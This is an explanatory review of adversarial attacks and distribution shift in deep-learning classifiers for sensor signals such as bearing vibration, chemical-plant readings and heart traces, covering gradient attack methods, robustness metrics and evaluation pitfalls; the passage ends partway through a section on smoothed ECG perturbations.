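# Adversarial Attacks and Distribution Shift in Sensor-Based Deep-Learning Classifiers

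## What can go wrong with a trained sensor classifier?

A sensor classifier is a program that takes a short stretch of measurements, called a window, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Factories use them to recognise damaged bearings from a machine's vibration. Watches use them to tell walking from climbing stairs, and medical devices use them to sort heartbeats. Many researchers now build these classifiers as deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples what to look for in the signal, whereas earlier methods relied on features that an engineer picked by hand.

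These networks often score close to 100% on test data that resemble the training data. Two things can lower the score after training, even though the network itself has not changed. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters the signal to make the network err. In distribution shift, which many sensor papers call domain shift, the data change without anyone intending harm, for example because the machine carries a different load, a different person wears the sensor, or the strap has moved from the arm to the leg.

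### From vibration to fault label

Rolling bearings have become a standard test case, partly because several universities have published recordings of them. *A New Deep Learning Model for Fault Diagnosis* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes a network for classifying such recordings. Researchers still used the network as a baseline in 2025, and the way it turns a signal into a label is typical.

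An accelerometer on a motor test rig at Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) recorded vibration 12,000 times a second. Zhang and colleagues cut the recordings into windows of 2,048 samples, each about a sixth of a second long. The shaft turns once in roughly 400 samples, so each window covers about five revolutions, enough for a damaged spot to affect the signal several times.

Normalisation puts the window on a standard scale before it enters the network. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Rotating Machinery Intelligent Diagnosis* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared three common methods. Max–min normalisation subtracts the window's smallest value and divides by its range, so every sample lies between 0 and 1. A variant scales the result to between −1 and 1. Z-score normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. For example, for a window of four samples, (1, −1,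 3, −3), in metres per second squared, max–min normalisation gives (0.67, 0.33, 1, 0). The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so z-score normalisation gives (0.45, −0.45, 1.34, −1.34).

The choice of normalisation determines which changes in the signal reach the network. If the software scales each window by its own mean and standard deviation, a sensor that reads 20% too high has no effect, because the factor cancels, and so does a constant offset. But the overall strength of the vibration also cancels, and strength can be a sign of wear. Scaling by the mean and standard deviation of the whole training set preserves both the strength and the sensor's error. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, compared both methods with no normalisation. On a bearing dataset from the University of Ottawa, all five networks they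 tested performed best without normalisation.

Zhang and colleagues use a one-dimensional convolutional network. Its first layer has 16 kernels, each a list of 64 weights. A kernel multiplies the first 64 samples of the window by its weights and adds up the products, then moves on by 16 samples and repeats, producing 128 outputs along the window. The output is large wherever the signal resembles the pattern of the weights. Kernels this wide also dampen high-frequency noise. The network then sets negative outputs to zero and keeps the larger of each neighbouring pair (max pooling), leaving 64 values per kernel. Four more rounds of convolution and pooling, with kernels only three values wide, shrink the window to 3 values in each of 64 channels.

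A layer of 100 units combines these 192 numbers, and the output layer produces ten scores, z₁ to z₁₀. One stands for a healthy bearing. The other nine stand for damage to the ball, the inner ring or the outer ring, at three sizes each. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

qⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The network picks the label with the largest share, so even a small change in the signal can change the label if it pushes another score above the leading one. The shares also add up to 1 for every input, even one unlike anything in the training data, and the network has no output for "none of these". When trained on 19,800 windows, the network correctly labelled every test window from the same three motor loads.

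### Attacks and their budgets

An attack on a trained classifier changes the input, not the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) defines the altered input X′ as an adversarial example of a time series X if the classifier assigns them different labels although ‖X′ − X‖ₚ ≤ ε. The difference X′ − X is the perturbation, and ε is the budget. An attacker can fix the budget and look for a perturbation within it that causes an error, or look for the smallest perturbation that causes one.

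One example comes from food inspection. A network correctly classifies a coffee sample as Robusta from its spectrum, but after a small perturbation to the spectrum, it classifies the sample as Arabica, the more valuable bean. A dishonest seller could exploit this to pass off Robusta as Arabica.

The subscript p says how to measure the size of the perturbation. For a perturbation δ, the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change. Three perturbations of the four-sample window show how much the choice matters:

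| Perturbation δ | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| (0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0.4, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

All three have the same L1 norm, but only the first fits an L∞ budget of 0.1. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every sample slightly but rules out spikes, while an L1 budget allows one large spike or many tiny changes. An L∞ budget of ε also permits a larger L2 norm on longer windows, up to ε√T for T samples, which is about 45ε for 2,048 samples.

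The units of a perturbation cause more confusion than the choice of norm. If the attacker perturbs the toy window after z-score normalisation, a change of 0.1 corresponds to 0.22 metres per second squared at the sensor, compared with 0.6 after max–min normalisation. Two studies that both report ε = 0.1 may therefore have tested quite different attacks.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. For the gradient attacks common in sensor research, the model's parameters are enough, because the attacker can use them to compute how changing each sample in the window affects the error. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send windows to the model and read its outputs, which may be scores or only labels. NIST places grey-box cases in between,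 such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box tests describe a worst case, and few real attackers on a factory floor would start with that much knowledge.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, such as "healthy" for a cracked inner ring. This difference matters to a maintenance team because confusing a small crack with a larger one still leads to an inspection, whereas a "healthy" label could mean the crack isn't inspected.

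### Shifts and sensor faults

Distribution shift happens without anyone attacking the model. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), a benchmark for recognising human activities from worn sensors, defines the problem formally. Each source of training data has a joint distribution P(x, y) of windows x and labels y, and the setting in which the model must work has a distribution that differs from all of them. The benchmark's test cases are a new person, a new sensor position, a new dataset and a later period. For machines, *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring* (Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider, 2025) lists changes in temperature, speed, load and pressure, and the replacement of one machine by another. Han, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 200 studies for *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* and found "multimode", "variable working conditions" and several other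 terms for what they regard as one concept.

The joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), and either factor can change. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given window stays the same. For example, a bearing under a heavier load produces windows that were not in the training data, but their correct labels are unchanged. Under concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so the same window now has a different correct label. One of the datasets that Goodarzi and colleagues use suggests how this could happen. The task is to estimate the concentration of naphthalene from a gas sensor while ethanol is also in the air. If ethanol also affects the signal, the same reading can correspond to different amounts of naphthalene on different days.

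A sufficiently good rule could in principle stay accurate under covariate shift. But under concept shift, no fixed rule from window to label is right in both settings, so someone has to supply new labels or a further measurement, perhaps of the ethanol in this case. Either shift can cause a fall in accuracy, and a new machine or a new wearer may well cause both shifts.

A sensor fault is an unintentional measurement error, such as slow drift, added noise, a stuck reading or a gap in the data. It can occur even when the bearing is turning just as before. It is not an attack, because nobody chose the error with the model in mind. A lasting fault changes the distribution of the windows, so Lu and colleagues count sensor drift among the causes of distribution shift. Sensor faults are still worth naming separately because a technician can recalibrate or replace a bad sensor, whereas the classifier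 has to handle ordinary variation such as a new load or a new wearer.

An adversarial perturbation can be much weaker than random noise that a classifier tolerates. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to their test windows and measured it by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 10 · log₁₀ of the signal's power divided by the noise's power, in decibels. At 0 decibels, where the two are equally strong, the network with first-layer kernels 64 samples wide labelled 82% of windows correctly. At 10 decibels, where the noise has a tenth of the signal's power, it labelled 99.8% correctly. An L∞ budget of 0.1 on a z-scored window limits a perturbation to a hundredth of the signal's power, which is a ratio of at least 20 decibels. The perturbation therefore has at most a tenth of the power of noise that had almost no effect on the network's accuracy, so any harm it does must come from its shape,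 which the attacker chooses.

### Scoring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of correct labels on unaltered test windows from the same conditions as the training data. Robust accuracy is the same share after a stated attack with a stated budget. Attack success rate is the share of correctly labeled windows that the attack turns into errors. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 windows correctly and an attack turns 380 of those into errors. Clean accuracy is 95%, attack success rate is 380/950 = 40%, and robust accuracy is 570/1,000 = 57%. As long as the attack corrects none of the original mistakes, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

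Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. A better attack with the same budget may find errors that the first one missed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy. The success rate of a targeted attack can also understate the classifier's errors, because a window that receives a wrong label other than the target counts as a failed attack but is still misclassified.

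The corresponding measure for distribution shift is accuracy on a condition absent from training. It has no budget because nothing limits how far a new machine may differ from the old one, and Goodarzi and colleagues concede that the size of the shifts in their tests remains unclear. Accuracy also depends on how common each label is. If 5% of windows come from faulty bearings, a program that labels every window "healthy" is 95% accurate.

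### Why random tests hide shift

Researchers usually estimate accuracy with random K-fold validation. They shuffle all windows, divide them into K parts, train on K − 1 parts and test on the remaining one, repeating until each part has served as the test set. Leave-one-group-out validation instead divides the windows by load, machine, person or sensor position, so each test uses a group that was left out of training entirely. Goodarzi and colleagues ran both on seven industrial tasks, with as many random folds as there were groups. Models reached near-perfect accuracy on five tasks when windows were shuffled, but came close to that on only two when whole groups were held out.

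Shuffling hides the shift because it puts near-copies of the test windows into the training set. The simplest case is when windows overlap. If each window starts one sample after the last, a recording of 60,000 samples yields 57,953 windows of 2,048 samples, and neighbours share all but one sample. Zhao and colleagues warned in 2020 that a random split of overlapping windows leaks test data, and suggested splitting recordings by time. But that is not enough, because even windows that don't overlap come from the same bearing in the same housing, and a network can learn to recognise the bearing. In the CWRU data, each combination of damage type, size and location belongs to a single physical bearing, so a network that identifies the bearing can get the label right without recognising the damage. The perfect score of 2017 therefore doesn't show whether the network learned to recognise the damage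 or the bearings.

Vieira and colleagues trained networks on vibration data from Paderborn University and tested each trained network on several test sets. They measured the area under the ROC curve, averaged over fault types. This area is the chance that a window with the fault gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. The average was 99% on later segments of recordings used in training, 87% on known bearings under an operating condition absent from training, and 54% on bearings absent from training. The results varied widely between splits, but the order is clear. A poorer training set cannot explain it, because only the test set changed.

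The middle figure shows that leave-one-group-out validation can still leak. If a researcher holds out a load but uses the same bearings for training and testing, the test covers only a new load, and part of the leak remains. Goodarzi and colleagues grouped their CWRU data by load, and CWRU was one of their two near-perfect cases. Using the same bearings for both is common. Of the 18 bearing papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not specify the method. All 18 reported results above 94%. The held-out group should be whatever will be new in use, and it must be kept out of tuning too. When Lu and colleagues used the test group to choose settings, accuracy rose by nearly two percentage points.

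### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Many fault-diagnosis papers that use the word "adversarial" involve no attacker. Domain-adversarial training is a method for countering distribution shift. It adds a small second network that learns to predict, from the first network's internal features, which load, machine or person a window of sensor data came from. The first network learns to classify faults correctly while producing features that make this prediction difficult. If this works, windows from different conditions have similar internal features, and one decision rule can classify them all. Lu and colleagues list the method among ways to align features, and Han and colleagues describe "adversarial domain adaptation" networks intended to narrow the gap between operating conditions.

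The adversary here is part of the training procedure, and nobody perturbs a signal within a budget. In the security sense, adversarial training means training on windows perturbed to mislead the model as it learns. A paper can therefore report success with an "adversarial" method for bearings without testing any attacks.

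## How do gradient attacks work on time series?

An attacker with a copy of a trained network can calculate how each sample in a window affects the network's error, without knowing anything about bearings or heartbeats. Gradient attacks use that calculation to construct a perturbation. Researchers developed the common attacks for images and then applied them to sensor signals with few changes. The mathematics carries over well, but the limits on perturbation size often don't, because a signal has physical units and is usually normalised before it reaches the network.

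### The optimisation problem

Training adjusts a network's weights to make a number called the loss small. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the share that the softmax function gives to the correct label. If that share is 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the loss is 2.30. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the window to make the same loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

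maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the window, y its correct label, L the loss and δ the perturbation. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues pose the problem the other way round and look for the smallest δ that changes the label. The first version suits a tester who wants robust accuracy at a fixed budget. The second gives each window its own distance to an error, and the tester can then count how many windows have a distance below any chosen ε.

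Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* that proving no permitted perturbation causes an error is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Gradient attacks search only part of the permitted range, so the robust accuracy they measure is only an upper bound on the true value.

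### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The gradient of the loss with respect to the window is a list of numbers, g₁ to gₙ, one for each sample. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that sample increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, also computes this gradient.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the loss as linear near the original window:

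L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

Each term contains only one sample's change, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. If no sample may move by more than ε, the best choice is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative. The altered window is therefore

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. For a four-sample window with gradient (0.3, −0.1, −0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the predicted rise is 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11. The second sample moves as far as the third, although it matters only a fifth as much, because an L∞ budget gives every sample its own allowance. Under an L2 budget the samples share one allowance, and the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and moves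 the window so as to reduce it.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why such a crude step works. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 400 samples by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the products. It labels the window "damaged" if the total is positive and "healthy" if it is negative. For a window that scores +1.2, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 lowers every sample that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every other sample by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so all 400 changes lower it by 400 × 0.005 = 2.0. The score falls to −0.8 and the label becomes "healthy".

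Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has the same average power as the attack. Each sample still contributes about 0.005 to the score, but with a random sign, so most contributions cancel. Variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the total is 0.005 × √400 = 0.1. To change the label, the noise would have to move the score by 12 standard deviations, which practically never happens.

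The attack thus moves the score 20 times as far as typical noise of the same strength. When all contributions point the same way, their total grows in proportion to the number of samples, whereas the total of random contributions grows with the square root of that number. For 400 samples, the ratio is 400/√400 = 20. For the 2,048-sample bearing windows that Zhang and colleagues used, it is 45.

The square root is an upper limit, reached when all weights are equally large. In general, the factor is the L1 norm of the weights divided by their L2 norm, and it falls to 1 if the classifier relies on a single sample. An attacker's advantage over noise is therefore greatest when the classifier's output depends slightly on every sample in the window.

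Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because their designers choose nearly linear components, which are easy to train. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. For a deep network, FGSM relies on a linear approximation, whose error grows with the size of the step.

### Many steps: BIM and PGD

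The basic iterative method (BIM) replaces the single large step with several small ones and recomputes the gradient each time. It works as follows:

1. Start from the original window.
2. Compute the gradient at the current window and move each sample by a step size α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip the result. Any sample that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to the nearest permitted value.
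4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with k counting the steps,

xᵏ⁺¹ = clip(xᵏ + α · sign(∇L(xᵏ, y))), with limits x − ε and x + ε.

For example, a sample might have an original value of 0.45, with a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.04. If the gradient stays positive, the sample moves to 0.49, then 0.53, then 0.57, which clipping reduces to 0.55. If the gradient then turns negative, the sample moves back to 0.51. FGSM would have moved the sample to 0.55 in its only step.

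Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update. Step 3 is a projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. This means clipping each sample for an L∞ budget, or shrinking the whole perturbation until its norm is ε for an L2 budget. As *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses the term, PGD differs from BIM by starting at a random point within the budget. A tester can run PGD from several starting points and count the window as misclassified if any run succeeds.

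The number of steps times the step size α must be at least ε, or the attack can't use its whole budget. With a random start, it may need up to twice that distance. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, used steps of 0.0005 and a budget of 0.1. In 1,000 steps, a sample could move 0.5, well above the 0.2 that a random start may require. But when α is as large as ε, each step is as coarse as FGSM's single step.

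PGD became the standard test largely because of an experiment on images. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss. They didn't rule out that such perturbations exist in rare, isolated places, and a sensor network's loss may be less regular than that of the image networks they tested.

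### Attacks with other objectives

DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary, the set of windows at which two labels have equal scores. Let D be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so D is negative when the network is right. The attack treats D as linear and takes the shortest step that would bring it to zero. In the L2 norm, that step is |D| · ∇D / ‖∇D‖₂². The attack then recomputes D and its gradient and repeats the step until the label changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification* (Benegui and Ionescu, 2020) reports that three rounds can be enough.

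The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), combines size and success in one quantity and minimises it:

‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ)

The function h is zero or negative exactly when the network misclassifies the window. A common choice is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any wrong label, with negative values set to zero. Increasing the constant c puts more weight on causing a misclassification and less on keeping the perturbation small. The original attack had three versions, which measured the perturbation by the L2 norm, the L∞ norm or L0, the number of changed samples.

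The Jacobian-based saliency map attack changes few samples in the signal. For each sample, it computes how strongly a change would raise the target label's score and lower the others. The attacker changes the highest-ranked samples, recomputes the ranking and repeats until the label switches. On a vibration signal, this may produce a few conspicuous spikes.

Applied to the window of 400 samples that scores +1.2, the attacks would produce these perturbations:

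| Attack | Objective | Change to the window |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM, PGD | Highest loss within ε = 0.1 | Every sample by 0.1 |
| DeepFool (L2) | Shortest path to the boundary | Every sample by just over 0.06 |
| Carlini–Wagner (L2) | Small perturbation that causes an error | Every sample by just over 0.06 |
| Saliency map | Few changed samples | 13 samples by 2 each |

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner agree here only because the classifier is linear. On a deep network they can end up in different places.

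### Early results: 2019 and 2020

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series that includes heart signals, food spectra and household power use. With ε = 0.1, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43% on average and BIM by 57%. On one food dataset, BIM lowered accuracy from 80% to 21%. The attacks used the network's own predictions instead of the correct labels, so an attacker would not need to know the true class.

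Short series were harder to attack. The second hardest dataset had the shortest series in the archive, at 24 samples, for which the square-root argument gives a factor of less than 5. Length was not the only influence, since three of the six hardest datasets contained simulated signals. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suspect that people designed those classes to look clearly different, so small changes could not turn one into another.

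A year later, Benegui and Ionescu attacked networks that identify a phone's user from how the phone moves when the user taps the screen. Each recording lasts 1.5 seconds and has six channels, three from the accelerometer and three from the gyroscope. Four convolutional networks, with 4 to 12 layers, learned to tell 50 users apart and misclassified 4% to 8% of unaltered test taps. When the attacker had a copy of the network, FGSM, DeepFool and the saliency-map attack raised the error rate to between 99.5% and 100%.

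Those rates show that nearly every tap has an adversarial version, but not how small the change can be. The paper doesn't state ε, and its version of FGSM increased the perturbation until the network made an error. The networks also took images as input, which Benegui and Ionescu built by repeating the six signals in a fixed pattern. An attack on the image can change two copies of the same reading differently, and no readings from a phone's sensors could produce such an image.

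### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, controlled the budget much more carefully. They used the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant long used to test fault detection. Each window holds 32 consecutive readings from 52 sensors, or 1,664 numbers, and the classifier labels it as normal operation or one of 28 faults. The researchers scaled every sensor to a standard deviation of 1, so ε = 0.1 is a tenth of each sensor's original standard deviation.

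They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats the window as one long list; a gated recurrent unit network (GRU), which reads the window step by step; and a temporal convolutional network (TCN). Without an attack, the three labelled 89%, 91% and 90% of windows correctly. The next table gives their accuracy, in per cent, at the smallest and largest budgets. "Random signs" shifts every reading by ε up or down with equal chance. "FGSM on a copy" is a black-box attack that uses gradients from another network trained to imitate the one under attack.

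| Attack | MLP, ε = 0.015 | GRU, ε = 0.015 | TCN, ε = 0.015 | MLP, ε = 0.30 | GRU, ε = 0.30 | TCN, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 89 | 90 | 89 | 50 | 40 | 42 |
| FGSM | 60 | 55 | 57 | 46 | 30 | 31 |
| FGSM on a copy | 65 | 71 | 62 | 31 | 28 | 33 |
| PGD | 54 | 53 | 55 | 46 | 14 | 29 |
| DeepFool | 61 | 50 | 57 | 24 | 26 | 31 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 61 | 54 | 58 | 24 | 22 | 19 |

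At the smallest budget, the perturbation is at least 36 decibels weaker than the variation in the signal. Perturbations of that size with random signs barely reduced accuracy, while FGSM lowered each network's accuracy by about 30 percentage points or more. Both methods change every reading by the same amount, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of signs.

At ε = 0.30, however, random signs alone cut accuracy to 50% or less, so much of the loss at that budget depends little on how the attacker chooses the signs. The plant's classifiers also tolerate noise far less well than the bearing network of Zhang and colleagues, which was almost unaffected by noise of about the same relative strength.

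The most damaging attack differed between models. At the largest budget, it was PGD for the GRU and Carlini–Wagner for the TCN. A few of the results look doubtful. The MLP's results for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are identical at every budget, which may be a transcription error. The GRU's accuracy under FGSM run on a copy barely changes up to ε = 0.27, then drops from 39% to 28% at ε = 0.30.

### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

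Most recent studies still use attacks from 2014 to 2017 as their baselines. Han tested InceptionTime, a convolutional network for time series, on the 2018 edition of the UCR archive, which has 128 datasets. Perturbations of at most 0.1 reduced its accuracy from 82% to 49% with FGSM, 45% with BIM and with Carlini–Wagner, and 44% with PGD. Two attacks designed for time series, one of which produces smooth perturbations, reduced it to 48% and 46%. On a ResNet, accuracy under FGSM and PGD differed by less than one percentage point. Taking multiple gradient steps instead of one therefore made the attacks only slightly more effective on these undefended networks.

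*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) compared FGSM with a ten-step version of BIM on three datasets and three networks. The ten-step attack had the higher fooling rate (the share of windows whose predicted label changes) in eight of the nine cases. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, FGSM changed 6% of a convolutional network's predicted labels and the ten-step attack changed 99%. The exception was a recurrent network for household power data, where the rate fell from 36% with FGSM to 11% with ten steps.

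PGD's success rate also varied widely in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), from about 54% to nearly 100% depending on the dataset. The classifiers tested included one built on TimesFM 2.5, a large pretrained time-series model, so size and pretraining do not make a network immune. For radio signals, *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) reports that PGD caused 8.5% more misclassification than a one-step attack at the largest budget, even though the network had a defence. One-step tests are still common; for example, *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for auditing seizure detectors, uses FGSM with ε from 0.01 to 0.10.

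For their own attack, Baronov and colleagues instead train a second network to generate the perturbations, an approach that Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) had tried in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*.

### When a failed attack misleads

A one-step attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is because the loss may not keep rising as the perturbation grows. Suppose raising a sample by 0.03 increases the loss, but raising it further reduces the loss again. FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves past the peak and may reach a point where the network is right again, whereas small steps stay near the peak. This may be why FGSM did so badly on GunPoint. More steps don't always help, since the ten-step attack had the lower success rate on the power data. But if both attacks had the same budget, that lower rate can't mean the network was safer, because every perturbation that FGSM found was also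 available to the ten-step attack. A careful tester therefore runs several attacks and counts a window as robust only if all of them fail.

A second cause, gradient masking, also makes multi-step attacks fail. The network is still vulnerable, but its gradients no longer point towards inputs it misclassifies. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced one case to the softmax function. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, which makes the scores entering softmax very large. Softmax then gives the correct label a probability so close to 1 that the loss hardly changes with the input, and standard attacks fail. After scaling the scores down and making two other small changes, Carlini and Wagner produced the intended wrong label for 96.4% of the digit images they attacked.

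The Tennessee Eastman results show the same pattern. Pozdnyakov and colleagues tried distillation as one defence, and at ε = 0.30 the distilled MLP kept 88% accuracy under both FGSM and PGD. Its accuracy was only 24% under Carlini–Wagner and 31% under FGSM perturbations computed on a copy of the model. Even the undefended MLP shows signs of masking, because its accuracy was 46% under attacks using its own gradients but 31% under attacks using a copy's gradients. An attacker with full access could also have used the copy's perturbation, so 46% overestimates the model's accuracy under a full-access attack.

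*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) reports that a small convolutional network for brain signals keeps an average accuracy of 99.97% under adversarial conditions. Its results are for FGSM, a one-step attack. The network may be robust, but curvature or masking could also explain high accuracy under such an attack. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to test defences with powerful attacks. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Croce and Hein later introduced AutoAttack to make robustness tests more reliable. It combines several complementary attacks and has no settings for the tester to choose. When its developers applied it to published image models, the measured robustness of many fell significantly.

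Even the choice of software library can affect measured robustness. Fink and colleagues ran PGD with identical settings in two widely used libraries and got robust accuracies of 79.4% and 83.8% for the same network.

### Units and normalisation

Recent papers state budgets in several ways. Han allows changes of ±0.1, and Baronov and colleagues allow 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. The radio study sets limits of −30 to −10 decibels on the perturbation's power relative to noise. For heart signals, *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) gives 10 microvolts as a typical limit for imperceptible noise, which a cardiologist can compare directly with the height of a heartbeat. Ranking these budgets requires knowing the scale of each signal and where in the processing the attack acts.

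Fink and colleagues' network helps operators at CERN's Large Hadron Collider align crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam. It classifies windows of data from two radiation monitors and labeled 93.9% of 296 test windows correctly. The software scales each channel by the window's own mean and standard deviation, then pads short windows with zeros to a fixed length.

Attack software normally perturbs the network's input, which here is the normalised window. But the normalised part always has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the attacker can't choose its samples freely. If a perturbation adds 0.1 to every sample, the mean becomes 0.1, and no monitor reading could produce that window. Attack software may also change the zeros that pad a short window, although no sensor measured them.

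When Fink and colleagues ignored these limits, their software gave a robust accuracy of 9.5%. They then converted each altered window back into a monitor signal and counted it only if it stayed within the budget and still fooled the complete system. Robust accuracy rose to 76.7%, so most of the apparently successful attacks were impossible in practice. They fixed this by perturbing the raw signal and making normalisation part of the network, so that the gradient includes its effect. Robust accuracy under PGD was then 79.4% both before and after the check.

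They also gave each channel its own limit, because the same absolute change matters much more on a channel with little variation. Based on the noise in normal recordings, they allowed a disturbance of up to 0.10 standard deviations shared by both channels, plus up to 0.02 standard deviations of separate noise in each. Halving these limits raised robust accuracy to 87.2%, and doubling them lowered it to 39.2%. Robust accuracy is therefore of little use for judging this classifier unless the limits are reported with it.

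An attack on a time series must also change each reading consistently. A monitoring system usually classifies overlapping windows, so the same reading appears in many of them. An attacker who perturbs each window separately may give one reading several different values, which can't happen in a real recording. Fink and colleagues therefore optimised a single perturbation for a run of consecutive windows in one scan. Within their usual budget, it changed the label throughout the run from "channeling", the sign of a well-aligned crystal, to a less desirable state, so an operator could have missed the correct alignment.

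## How are attacks made to look like real signals?

An attack can stay within its size limit, ε, and still be easy to spot. FGSM and PGD push most samples in a signal up or down by nearly the full ε, and the direction often flips from one sample to the next. Texture hides this noise in a photograph, but a heartbeat trace is smooth between beats, so the noise makes it look jagged there. Several groups have therefore tried other limits meant to keep an altered signal believable. Only one of the studies below asked specialists to judge the result.

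### Why size is a poor guide

A sine wave with an amplitude of 1 and 100 samples per cycle never changes by more than 0.063 between neighbouring samples. Adding 0.1 to every even sample and subtracting 0.1 from every odd one adds jumps of 0.2 between neighbours, which makes the smooth curve jagged. This perturbation has an L∞ norm of 0.1 and, over one cycle, an L2 norm of 1. Delaying the wave by five samples is a larger change by both measures, with an L∞ norm of 0.31 and an L2 norm of 2.2. But the delayed wave is still a smooth sine wave, so someone who saw only that wave could not tell it had been changed.

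Some small changes to a signal are physically impossible. For example, the liquid in a large tank can't heat and cool by a degree ten times a second. An attacker can still edit the stored temperature readings to show this, but a simple plausibility check would reject them.

A perturbation budget can also be large enough to turn a window from one class into another. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, examined HAPT, a dataset of human activities and changes of posture. Several perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack had an L∞ norm of at least 1.5, while many pairs of windows with different labels were less than 1.5 apart. If an altered window resembles another activity, a classifier that changes its answer accordingly isn't making a mistake. The comparison shows that a budget this large can't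 guarantee that the original label is still correct. It doesn't prove that any label became wrong, since a perturbation of 1.5 may point away from the other class.

### Smooth changes to heart traces

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that sorts electrocardiograms (ECGs) into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. The data were 8,528 recordings from a public competition in 2017, each between 9 and about 60 seconds long. The network was 88% accurate on the tenth of the recordings kept for testing. PGD left square steps in the traces that no heart would produce, so the researchers changed what the attack optimises:

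x′ = x + the average of θ ∗ K₁, …, θ ∗ K₅

Here θ is a list of raw changes, each limited to ±10 on the scale of the recordings. Each K is a Gaussian kernel, which replaces every value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The five kernels are 5 to 19 samples wide. PGD adjusts θ, but the network receives only the smoothed version. Each kernel's weights are positive and add up to 1, so the smoothed changes also stay within ±10.

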